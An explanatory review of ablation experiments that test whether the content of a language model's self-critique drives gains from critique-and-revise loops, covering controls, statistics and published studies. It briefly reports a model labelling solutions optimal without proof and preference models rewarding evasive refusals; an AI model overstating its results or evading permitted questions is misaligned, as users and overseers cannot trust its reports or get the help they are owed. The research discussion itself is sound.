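# Does the content of a self-critique matter? Ablation experiments on language models that critique and revise their own answers

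## How a critique-and-revise loop works, and how its gain can be taken apart

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. It answers a question by writing a continuation. The first answer is often not the best one the model can give, so a popular remedy is to have the model write a critique of that answer and then answer again with the critique added to its input. Coding assistants run this loop when a program fails its tests, and developers also use it to make training data.

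Scores often rise after such a revision. The natural explanation is that the model found, described and fixed its mistake, but the gain may have other causes. For example, a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds even without a critique. Researchers test the natural explanation with content ablations, which change or remove the critique's content and keep the rest of the loop the same. They might replace the critique with one written for a different answer, or with a few lines of filler. If the score is as high as it was with the original critique, the critique's content did not produce the gain.

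### The loop and its variants

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes the loop in three steps. A model writes a first draft. A critic reads the task and the draft and writes a critique. A reviser reads all three and writes a new answer. In self-refinement, one model is both critic and reviser. The best-known loop of this kind is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023).

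The reviser receives the critic's work only as text. An experimenter can therefore run a content ablation by replacing the critique with any other text while keeping the task, the draft and the reviser the same.

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, a task adapted from an example that Madaan and colleagues use, and its first draft is this:

```
def total(n):
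    result = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        result += i
    return result
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so the function never adds n itself. For n = 4, it returns 6 instead of 10. The table shows the texts an experimenter might give the reviser, all invented for this draft.

| Condition | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate critique | Names a real fault of this draft | "• The loop stops at n − 1 and leaves out n: for 4 the result is 6, not 10. • Let the range run to n + 1." |
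| Generic critique | Would fit almost any draft and names no particular fault | "• The logic may contain an error. • Check that the code does everything the task asks." |
| Mismatched critique | Real and specific, but written for a different task or draft | "• The function counts only lower-case vowels, so 'Apple' gives 1, not 2. • Convert the word to lower case first." |
| Wrong critique | Concerns this draft and makes a false claim about it | "• The total starts at 0, which makes every result too small by one. • Start it at 1." |
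| Shape-matched placebo | Filler with the layout of a real critique and no information about the task | "• People write software for many purposes. • Some programs are long and others are short." |
| Retry cue | A bare message that the draft failed, with no diagnosis | "That was wrong. Try again." |
| Direct revision | A request to revise, without any critique | "Revise your answer." |
| Blind resampling | A fresh attempt, with neither the draft nor a critique in view | The task alone |

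A reviser that fully followed the wrong critique would change the 6 to a 7, but revisers do not always follow critiques. Uptake is the extent to which the revision follows the critique. When uptake is low, even an exact critique may not affect the score.

The retry cue gives the model a fact it may not have had, which is that the draft is wrong. This fact is a correctness signal, meaning outside information from a source such as an answer key or a test. An accurate critique gives the same signal by naming a fault, so a fair control for the critique has to include it too. Otherwise, the measured effect of the diagnosis will include any effect of the correctness signal alone.

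Good placebos take some care to build. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, compared real test results with placebo bullets on small code models. Both conditions showed the model the same failed program, the same instruction to write a corrected solution and the same number of bullets. An automatic check kept function names, test lines and task identifiers out of the placebo, but the two texts could still differ in exact length and vocabulary. The filler consisted of generic statements about requirements, so it was close to a generic critique. In practice, placebo and generic-critique conditions differ only slightly.

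Mismatched texts have a different weakness, in that they can carry information by accident. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed calls to software tools, used the failure of another call as its placebo. That other call was an altered copy of the same reference call, so it shared most of its text with the action the experiment scored. An unrelated call would have been a cleaner control.

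Many published comparisons have no such controls. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) points out that refinement studies tend to vary the critic, the critique's content and wording, and the instructions all at once. That paper does the reverse of a content ablation. It fixes the score, main issue and recommendation in the feedback on a translation, and varies only the form and amount of detail.

### What goes into the gain

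Researchers usually report the gain from a critique-and-revise loop as the score of the revisions minus the score of the drafts. A positive difference does not show that the critique improved the answers, because several other things also changed between the draft and the revision.

A revision can improve on the draft for several reasons besides the specific information in the critique. First, models usually choose their words partly at random, so a fresh attempt can reach a right answer that the first one missed. Second, the model may be told that its draft was wrong. On a question with four options, a blind guess has a one in four chance of being right, and ruling out a wrong first choice raises that to one in three. Third, the reviser has more text in front of it and often writes more before settling on an answer, and that extra computation may help regardless of what the text contains.

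Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, add format correction to the list. Automatic graders look for a final answer in a fixed place or form, and they mark a draft wrong if they cannot find one. A revision with the same reasoning and a readable final line then counts as a success. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy exactly into three parts:

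change in accuracy = changes where the grader could read both answers + answers that became readable and right − right answers that became unreadable

Only the first part can reflect a change of answer. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, the format parts outweighed it. Because a newly readable answer might also be a different answer, the authors also extracted readable answers from reasoning the models had already written. This closed a median 71% of the gap between the total effect and the part with both answers readable. Most of the models were small, and the check on two very large ones had less statistical power, so the size of the format effect elsewhere is uncertain. In a content ablation, a placebo can still appear to repair a draft when the model only needed another chance to print its answer in a readable form.

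Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a loop that calls the model several times should be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of inference compute. One round of their loop takes three calls. But the match is rarely complete. İşcan gave every condition four new programs per task, but the prompts for blind resampling averaged about 406 characters, while those that contained a failed program reached 1,290 to 1,480.

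### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has produced 200 drafts that are wrong according to an answer key. The experimenter gives the model one new attempt at each task under four conditions. The placebo and the critique both come with the retry cue.

| Condition | Tasks solved, of 200 | Added at this step | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 40 | 40 | 57% |
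| Retry cue | 56 | 16 | 23% |
| Shape-matched placebo | 60 | 4 | 6% |
| The model's own critique | 70 | 10 | 14% |

A report that compares drafts with revisions would show a gain of 70 tasks, or 35 percentage points, and would probably attribute it to self-critique. Yet the model solves 40 tasks when it sees neither its draft nor a critique. The content effect is the difference in outcome between a relevant, accurate critique and the closest control without its information. When the model's own critique replaces the accurate one, the difference here is 10 tasks, which is 5 percentage points and 14% of the 70-task gain. Some of the model's own critiques will be inaccurate, so the 10 is net of the harm they do.

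The measured gain from the critique depends heavily on the control: it is 30 tasks over blind resampling but 14 over the retry cue. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) turns this into a rule with two gates. A condition with real content must first beat a baseline without the intervention, then beat a placebo of the same form. In one of the paper's tests, on 40 hard programming tasks, there were 12 passes on the screening tests with the placebo and 10 with the real error content. On those numbers, the content condition could not pass the second gate, even if it beat the baseline.

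The percentages in the last column assume that each ingredient contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is present. Suppose that a critique without the retry cue solved 65 tasks. An experimenter who added the critique straight after blind resampling would then credit it with 25 tasks and the cue with only 5. The critique's share of the 70 would be 36%, with the same model and tasks. When ingredients overlap, as a diagnosis and the news of failure surely do, their shares depend on the order in which they are added, so no single share is correct.

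A step can also combine two opposed effects. Moving from blind resampling to the retry cue both shows the model its draft and tells it that the draft failed. If seeing the draft reduced the number of tasks solved by 10, being told of the failure would have to increase it by 26 for the total to rise by 16.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports a real case of this problem. It built such a ladder for small code models, with up to eight retries per task. Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% after seeing its failed programs and their test results. Blind resampling reached 74.9%, and showing the model its failed program with only a notice of failure reached 68.8%, the same as real feedback. The total gain of 12.2 points therefore splits into +18.3 for resampling, −6.1 for adding the failed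 program and notice, and 0 for adding the test results. Resampling accounts for 150% of the gain, which is arithmetically correct but makes no sense as a share. It is better to report the counts for each condition, with percentages as a rough guide where all the steps are positive.

### What disappears when only wrong drafts are revised

The invented example began with only wrong drafts. Many real experiments do the same, sometimes to save money and sometimes because a failed test starts the loop in ordinary use. This design is sensible for studying what helps after a known failure. It cannot show whether a loop is worth running on drafts of unknown quality, because it rules out false flips, in which the reviser changes a correct first draft into an incorrect answer.

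Huang and colleagues showed how much it can matter whether the loop stops at correct answers. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% with its first drafts. When answer labels were used to stop the loop at every correct answer, the score rose to 89.7%. Without the labels, one round of critique and revision lowered the first-draft score to 38.1%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and this result is an extreme case. The labels prevented the model from revising correct drafts but did not explain what was wrong with the incorrect ones.

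Newer models lose fewer right answers when they revise, but they still lose some. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models revise every draft and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.56% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.32% from right to wrong, so its score rose only from 34.16% to 35.40%. If the same revisions had been applied only to the wrong drafts, the score would have been 44.72%. On a Boolean logic task, where a model can easily check its own solution, right-to-wrong changes made up at most 2.1% of all answers for any of the five models.

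A short formula makes the trade-off explicit. Chen and colleagues write the net gain from revising every draft as

net gain = (1 − a) × r − a × d

where a is the accuracy of the drafts, r the share of wrong drafts that the reviser repairs and d the share of right drafts that it damages. Suppose the 200 wrong drafts of the invented example came from 1,000 tasks, of which the model had solved 800. The loop repairs 70 of the 200, so r is 0.35. It then breaks even at 70 false flips among the 800 correct drafts, a damage rate of 8.75%. The better the drafts, the less damage the loop can afford.

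Testing only wrong drafts also distorts the comparison between kinds of critique. A retry cue and a generic complaint that the logic contains an error are both right whenever the draft is wrong, but they would be mistaken about a correct draft. An accurate critic can leave a correct draft alone, while a placebo's content gives no information about whether the draft is correct. Such experiments therefore overrate the loop as a whole and may underrate the value of good critique content.

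False critiques appear to cause much of the damage from self-correction. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials-science reasoning, self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong, the model had found fault with the correct answer.

### Paired comparison

In the worked example, the model solved 70 tasks with the critique and 60 with the placebo. Whether that gap of 10 is more than luck depends on how many tasks it solved in only one of the two conditions, which the totals don't show.

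Experimenters usually run both conditions on the same tasks, so each task yields a pair of results. Tasks that both conditions solve or both fail don't show which condition is better, so the comparison uses only the tasks that exactly one condition solves. Let b be the number that only the critique solves and c the number that only the placebo solves. If the content of the critique made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to count toward b or c. The McNemar test, introduced in 1947, uses this assumption to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

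Both of the following splits fit the totals of 70 and 60.

| | Critique alone (b) | Placebo alone (c) | Both | Neither | Exact one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 12 | 2 | 58 | 128 | 0.006 |
| Split B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | about 0.14 |

The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. Chance is unlikely to produce Split A but could plausibly produce Split B. In Split B, the placebo also solves 30 tasks that the critique misses. This is another reason to treat the shares in the worked example with caution, since the 40 tasks that blind resampling solves may not all be among the 70 that the critique solves.

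İşcan reports real counts of this kind from 290 cases in which a small model had failed a programming task in eight earlier attempts. Blind resampling solved 25 cases that a retry with only the failed program in view did not, and the retry solved 7 that resampling did not. The test excludes the other 258 cases because both methods had the same outcome. In a second comparison, showing the model the failed program with its test results solved 21 cases that showing only the program did not, and the reverse happened in 3. The net advantage is 18 cases in both comparisons, but the second has fewer reversals and so a smaller p-value, 0.00042 against 0.0021 after correction for multiple tests.

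A common approximation replaces the coin tosses with the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c), and larger values are stronger evidence of a difference. Renze and Guven (2024) used it in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* to compare revised answers with first drafts. They revised only wrong drafts, so, as they note, no answer could get worse and c was zero by design. The statistic then equals b, the number of repaired answers. On their exam of 1,000 questions, eleven repairs would be enough for p < 0.001, even if all were lucky second guesses. This design therefore makes a significant improvement over the first draft almost automatic. The informative test compares the critique with the retry cue or a placebo, because either condition could score higher.

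### Three positions

One view is that content matters because a specific critique helps the reviser find faults it would otherwise have left in place. A second view is that the gain comes from trying again, with a new sample and the information that the first answer failed, and that the wording of the critique is largely incidental. A third view, close to the conclusion of Kamoi and colleagues, is that content helps only when it provides information the model lacked, such as the result of running the program.

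## The case that the content of the critique produces the gain

A specific critique can show the reviser where a fault is and how to fix it. In the `total` example, a reviser with the accurate critique only has to change the end of a range. Without a critique, it has to find the missing n itself, and the same model has already overlooked it once.

If the content of a critique produces the gain, a vague critique should help less than a specific one, and a critique written for another task should not help at all. Revision should improve answers most when the critiques are accurate, and failed revisions should mostly follow bad critiques. Published results partly support each prediction, but the effects range from large to barely measurable, and every study below lacks at least one control that a sceptic would want.

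*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits this view. A model playing a text-based household game had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, saw both objects on desk 1, picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 to use a lamp and failed. It then wrote itself a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should start there. On the next trial it did so and succeeded, whereas a fresh attempt without the note would have had to start the search again.

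The model eventually completed 130 of 134 such tasks when it wrote these notes. When it restarted without them, it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. But the restarted model also did not see its failed run, which already recorded where the lamp was. To tell whether the note itself helped, the experiment would need a control in which the model sees the failed run without the note.

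### Specific, generic and absent feedback

The content view comes from *Self-Refine*. Madaan and colleagues gave the critic examples of critiques that were actionable, meaning they proposed a concrete change, and specific, meaning they pointed to particular phrases or lines in the draft. To test whether these properties matter, they compared the normal procedure with two altered versions. In one, the critic gave generic advice, such as to make the code more efficient, where a normal critique might point to repeated calculations in a loop. In the other, direct revision, the model could revise several times but received no feedback.

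| Task | Model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronym generation | GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

For code, the score is the percentage of programs that the model sped up. For the other two tasks, it is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the loop's output to the model's one-step answer.

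The order is the same in all three rows, but the gaps vary widely. Specific feedback beats generic feedback by 12 points on sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a positive review as negative or the reverse. On the other two tasks, the advantage is 1.5 points (about 15 of 1,000 programs) and 2.4 points (about 6 acronyms for 250 titles).

The code result is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of the programs in one step, so the whole loop gained 3.6 points, and Madaan and colleagues' own confidence intervals do not mark this gain as significant. Taken at face value, 0.9 points came from revising without feedback, 1.2 from adding generic feedback and 1.5 from making it specific. (The same subtraction doesn't work for the other tasks, because their scores are win rates against the one-step answer.)

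The zero for sentiment reversal may reflect a missing request for change more than a missing diagnosis. With no feedback, ChatGPT plausibly had no reason to change the review, and a reviser that returns its draft unchanged scores exactly zero because it can never beat that draft. A critique can supply the request. In one run that Madaan and colleagues print, GPT-4, as critic, agreed that a rewritten review was already very negative, then asked for an even more negative version. Generic feedback can request a change just as well, and it recovered 31.2 of the 43.2 points. The 12 points between specific and generic feedback are therefore the better estimate of what specificity adds here.

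A separate ablation on code also supports this view. One-step answers sped up 9.7% of the programs, two rounds without feedback 10.4%, and two rounds with feedback 15.6%, so 5.2 of the 5.9 points gained depended on feedback. But this ablation had no generic-feedback condition, so some of those 5.2 points might have come from any request for faster code.

Neither comparison includes a shape-matched placebo, so the experiments cannot show how much of each gap comes from differences in the amount of text and computation.

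### Leaving out the written explanation

*Reflexion* removes the critique but still gives the reviser a lot of other help. The model writes a program and up to six tests for it, then runs the tests. If one fails, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong and tries again with the old program, the test results and the explanation in view. Shinn and colleagues tried versions of this loop with GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming exercises.

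| Condition | Exercises solved, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 | 60% |
| Tests and retries, no written explanation | 30 | 60% |
| Written explanation and retries, no tests | 26 | 52% |
| Full loop | 34 | 68% |

Leaving out the explanation removed the whole gain over a single attempt, even though the model could still retry and see which tests had failed. Shinn and colleagues report that the tests and the compiler caught errors in this condition, but the new programs did not reflect that feedback. The content view predicts this result, because knowing which tests had failed helped only when the model also worked out what the failures meant.

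But the difference is only four exercises. Shinn and colleagues do not report how many exercises the model solved in only one of the two conditions, which the McNemar test requires. In the best case for the explanation, the model solved every exercise it solved without one, plus four more. Even then, the exact one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06. In the third row, the model had explanations but no tests, and it solved four fewer exercises than with a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues think that the model could not detect when its program was already correct and so kept editing working code.

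No control replaced the explanation with filler, so the extra text and computation alone might have produced some of the same effect.

A second ablation in *Reflexion* uses 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one condition, the model received the relevant passages and its most recent failed attempt. The other condition added its written reflection on that attempt, which raised accuracy by another 8 percentage points. This comparison is closer than the one in the household game, because both conditions include the failed attempt. With blind resampling in the same setup, no question that failed on the first trial succeeded on a later one, so lucky second guesses are an unlikely explanation. But the grader accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so a reflection could help just by getting the model to shorten its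 reply. Again, no condition replaced the reflection with filler.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, ran a newer version of this ablation on competition mathematics. Their method generates eight independent solutions and refines each one over four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, critiques it and then corrects it. The method then returns the most common of the eight final answers. For the ablation, they gave the corrector only the solution, without a critique.

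On the AMC benchmark, which uses problems from a school mathematics competition, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 27.5% without the critique and 32.5% with it. The steps between scores imply that the benchmark has 40 problems, which would mean the model solved 11 without the critique and 13 with it. They also imply 30 problems in each set from AIME, a harder competition in the same series.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B, without → with critique | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without → with critique |
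|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 5 |
| AMC | 40 | 11 → 13 | 26 → 27 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 278 → 290 | 402 → 408 |

The five-point gain on AMC amounts to two problems. Over the four benchmarks, the critique adds 17 correct answers in 600 for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one. On a fifth benchmark, OlympiadBench, the gains are 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points. The individual differences are small, but accuracy is higher with the critique in nine of the ten comparisons and equal in the tenth, so there is probably some real effect.

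It is hard to be confident in the result from any single benchmark. With the critique and eight starting solutions, the smaller model's AMC score was 27.5% after three rounds, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. Going from four rounds to five therefore lowered the score by five points, as much as removing the critique did.

The rest of the loop also contributed far more than the critique. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 29.4% with a majority vote over eight unrefined solutions. Refinement without a critique raised this to 55.6%, and the critique added another 2.4 points. More than nine-tenths of the gain came from the rewriting and correcting that the ablation left in place. On AMC, the critique accounted for a larger share of the gain, 5 of 15 points, but those 5 points again amount to two problems.

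Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique gives useful feedback and does more than increase the amount of text the model produces. Their ablation doesn't quite support this, because it removes one of the three calls in each round along with all the text that call produces. A fair control would replace the critique with filler of similar length, or with another round of plain rewriting.

Their worked example also raises doubts. The model was asked to find an angle and first reached the correct answer, 28°, by faulty reasoning. The critic objected to the reasoning and proposed that 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which gives x = −34°. The corrector ignored this equation, started again from the properties of an isosceles triangle and got 28° again. Bilal and colleagues treat the critique as the turning point of the run, and it may have been, but it worked more like a prompt to try again.

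### Moving critiques to other examples

Deleting a critique removes text and computation as well as the diagnosis. Shuffling critiques among examples avoids this problem, because the reviser still gets a critique of ordinary length, but one written for a different example. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used both controls, so it is the most direct of these tests on feedback written by a model.

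The task was to detect lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often deceive one another. The model was given the board state, the moves and a conversation between two players, and had to identify which messages were lies. The test set contained 915 messages in 102 conversations, all from one game. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the drafts. GPT-4 wrote the feedback in one version and GPT-3.5 wrote it in another, and GPT-4 then revised the drafts. The critic had no access to the correct answers. The critic and drafter were different models, so this is not strictly self-refinement.

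Banerjee and colleagues scored the answers with F1 for lies, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses lies or flags honest messages. Lies were rare, and random guessing scored 0.093. The percentages they report imply that GPT-4 scored about 0.22 when it answered in one step. The score after revision was about 0.28 with feedback from GPT-3.5 and about 0.30 with feedback from GPT-4.

They then changed only the feedback that the reviser saw:

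- With the text "No feedback." in place of the critique, the score fell significantly below the score with real feedback. It was slightly higher than that of the GPT-3 drafts, but this difference was not significant.
- With GPT-4's critiques shuffled among the conversations, the score also fell significantly.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the content of the feedback and a small part from asking again. They show the two drops in a chart without exact scores, so the content effect is hard to quantify.

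A comparison with human critics also suggests that the content of the critique matters. Three expert Diplomacy players wrote feedback on the same drafts, which GPT-4 then revised in the same way. Feedback from the best of the three led to a score of about 0.23, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4's feedback. The experts mostly addressed honest messages that the draft had flagged, while GPT-4 was better at pointing out lies that the draft had missed. The models' feedback was five to eight times as long as the experts', but length correlated only weakly with score for each critic. This makes length a less likely cause of the difference, though an experiment that controls for length would be stronger evidence.

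Shuffling critiques between conversations can make a correct critique wrong, because the messages in every conversation are numbered from 0. In one case, GPT-4 correctly pointed out that message 0 might be a lie. In another conversation, the same critique would refer to a different message 0, which is probably honest. The drop in score in the shuffled condition therefore combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Neutral filler of the same length would have separated the two effects.

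The "No feedback." condition may also understate how much a second attempt can improve an answer. After the feedback, the model was asked which messages it *still* considered lies. That wording encourages the model to keep or shorten the draft's list, and without feedback it has little reason to look for lies the draft missed.

When GPT-4 named an additional lie, it gave the reviser part of an answer as well as a comment on the draft. The reviser effectively had a second reading of the conversation by GPT-4, which the one-step baseline did not have. Another useful control would therefore replace the critique with an independent GPT-4 answer, written without sight of the draft. If that worked equally well, the content would still matter, but the gain would come from a second opinion rather than from criticism.

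### Accurate critiques and named defects

The studies so far remove or replace whole critiques. Other evidence comes from examining which critiques precede successful revisions. Madaan and colleagues read 70 runs of *Self-Refine* on code optimisation and school mathematics by hand, half of which had improved the draft. Of the 35 failures, 33% (about 12 runs) followed a critique that put the error in the wrong place, and 61% (about 21) followed one that suggested an unsuitable fix. The reviser mishandled good advice in only 6% (about 2).

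By this count, bad revisions nearly always came from bad critiques. But in 33% of the successful runs, the reviser fixed the draft even though the critique was partly wrong. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to write both a bad critique and a bad revision. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to correct the faulty critiques and rerun the revisions.

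The mathematics results in *Self-Refine* also fit the content view, because critiques that found no faults produced almost no gain. ChatGPT's accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%, and in 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good. But a model that has just been told its answer is fine is unlikely to make a real second attempt, so the other views also predict this result.

Madaan and colleagues' error analysis is less favourable for dialogue, where the task was to write a good reply in a conversation. They found incorrect feedback in 25% of their sample, generic feedback in 30% and wrong scores in 10%. These figures add up to 65%, so they appear to be shares of all the sampled cases rather than of the faulty critiques. The paper does not give the sample size.

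For the revisions, they report that the model withstood bad feedback in 60% of cases, ignored feedback in 25%, introduced a new problem in 20% and failed to withstand bad feedback in 10%. These figures add up to 115%, so the categories must overlap or have different bases. The text describes the 60% as how often the model withstood incorrect or generic feedback, which suggests a share of the cases with such feedback. If it is a share of the whole sample instead, the model withstood most of the bad feedback it received. On either reading, replies often turned out well without a useful critique. The analysis didn't test the same drafts with a good critique, so it can't show how much better the replies might have been with one.

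An accurate critique helps only if the model can use it to revise its answer. Madaan and colleagues tested their critique-and-revise loop with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, and supplied correct feedback by hand. The model often repeated its draft or generated a made-up conversation.

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent contrast between precise and vague feedback. Twelve current models wrote programs for large optimisation problems, such as packing items into as few bins as possible. Each task prescribed a method that divides the problem into a main problem and smaller subproblems. A program had to run within a minute, follow the prescribed method and come within 1% of the best possible result. GPT-6 Astra judged the code and gave a written reason whenever a program broke the method's rules.

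The models failed 119 of 972 first attempts, and Cheng and colleagues retried each failure in two ways. Regeneration, or blind resampling, started again from the original task. In reflection, the same model first diagnosed the failure from the code, its output and the judge's reason, and the next attempt started from the old program and the resulting advice. Reflection succeeded in 117 of 176 retries (66%), compared with 110 of 281 (39%) for regeneration.

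These percentages are of retries, not tasks. Each task allowed up to ten attempts and ended at the first success, so the hardest tasks contributed most of the failures. Reflection eventually solved 117 of the 119 failed cases, and regeneration solved 110. The first retry gives a cleaner comparison because both methods started from the same 119 failures. Reflection solved 94 on that retry, and regeneration solved 67.

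The benefit of reflection depended heavily on what the feedback contained. The next reflection attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had named a violation of the method, but in 25 of 64 when the program had merely missed the target and the feedback gave no cause. GPT-6 Luna, which mostly failed by missing the target, solved 75 of its 81 tasks within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

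A short explanation can correct an error that a model makes on every attempt, which resampling is unlikely to fix. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a program that found the best possible solution to a cutting problem but labelled it optimal without proving it. The judge explained the mistake, and the next program returned the same solution after checking that a proof was available. Without reflection, the model made the same labelling mistake in all ten attempts.

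It is uncertain how far this generalises. A missing proof check is easy to add once the model knows about it, while a program that misses the target may need a better algorithm, so the difference between 41 of 44 and 25 of 64 partly reflects how hard each kind of failure is to fix. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, also made 92 of the 96 unproven claims of optimality. If the grader had accepted such claims, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 cases to 8.

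The most important missing control is a condition that gives the model its old program and a retry cue but no diagnosis. Reflection supplied both the program and the diagnosis, and regeneration supplied neither, so the design does not separate their effects, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Showing a model its failed program can hurt, as Verma found with small code models, so the diagnosis might help more than the comparison suggests. It might also help less, if these stronger models can repair a program once they see it and know that it failed. The missing control would settle which is true.

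## The case that the second attempt produces the gain

If a model's revisions are as good without a critique as with one, the critique is not what improves the answer. The same seems to follow if answers improve after poor critiques, since a critique that misidentifies the error can hardly explain the correction. On this view, the model was already able to write the better answer and only needed a second attempt. Any prompt to try again should then help about as much as a good critique.

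### Critiques in *Constitutional AI*

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known comparison of critiqued and direct revisions. Anthropic wanted to train a less harmful assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so its researchers used a critique-and-revise loop to write training examples. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a fixed instruction to identify specific ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. They then instruct it to rewrite the answer without any such content, and the revision advises against hacking.

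For the ablation, Bai and colleagues left out the first instruction and the critique. They used a preference model to score the revisions made with and without a critique. A preference model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. Theirs was trained on comparisons of harmlessness, so a higher score means a less harmful revision.

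Smaller models scored higher with the critique. For large models, the researchers report no noticeable difference in the main text, but in a chart caption they call critiques "always slightly better". Both descriptions can be true if the advantage shrinks with model size but never disappears. The researchers also read samples from their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts.

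The researchers kept the critiques anyway, because a written critique may make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms. They used critiqued revisions for all later training, so it is unknown whether an assistant trained on revisions written without critiques would have behaved differently.

This is good evidence that a large model doesn't need a tailored critique to remove obvious harm. It is weaker evidence that critique content is useless, because the instruction for direct revisions also included some. It lists what to remove, such as racist, sexist, toxic and illegal material, which amounts to a generic critique. That critique was usually correct, since a purely helpful model tends to answer provocative prompts harmfully. In effect, the ablation compares a specific critique plus a generic one with the generic one alone.

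The wording of a revision request can matter more than most critiques do. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested different prompts for a second call to the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The model solved 95.1% of them on the first call. The score fell to 66.5% when the second prompt forced a rewrite, but was 96.3% when the prompt left the model free to keep its program. Almost any critique would look valuable compared with a control that used the forced rewrite.

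The harmlessness scores also have limits. Bai and colleagues warn that preference models become less well calibrated at high scores, and the revisions of large models presumably score high. They also suspect that some of their preference models rewarded evasive answers, because the workers who compared answers tended to favour evasive ones. If the harmlessness model had the same bias, a critique that turned a flat refusal into a thoughtful reply would not have raised the score.

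The poor critiques are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the example that the paper prints, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives tips. The first critique correctly identifies this as practical advice for committing a crime, and the first revision drops the tips and suggests food banks. The third critique recommends pointing out that theft is illegal, which the second revision had already done. The fourth warns that talk of the law may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned children. The model still followed it and removed the mention of the law from the last revision. So the large improvement came after a mostly accurate critique, and the changes that followed the inaccurate ones made little difference to harm.

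### Choosing among critiques or among revisions

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, but their model had no list of faults to remove when it revised directly. They trained models on human examples of several tasks, including summarising one aspect of a passage, criticising a summary, and revising a summary with or without a critique. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and the revision added this.

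Revisions based on a critique appeared to beat revisions made without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most likely to be helpful. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, although Saunders and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy.

This pattern is evidence for the content view. The reviser saw a single critique in either case, and it did better when that critique was a better one, which neither a second attempt nor extra text in the prompt can easily explain. But writing eight critiques costs roughly as much as writing eight answers. For a similar price, the model can write eight direct revisions and keep the one it rates least likely to contain a flaw, and this appeared to work at least as well and possibly better. A developer who wants good summaries should therefore probably pay for more revisions, even if the content of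 the critique does have an effect. (The selection also favours direct revisions, because the model compares finished summaries, while a promising critique can still lead to a bad one.)

The critiques contained information that was useful to people. Human checkers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques. In summaries that someone had written to be misleading, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. This gives some support to Bai and colleagues' decision to keep critiques for transparency, since a human reader may learn from a critique that the model didn't need for its revision.

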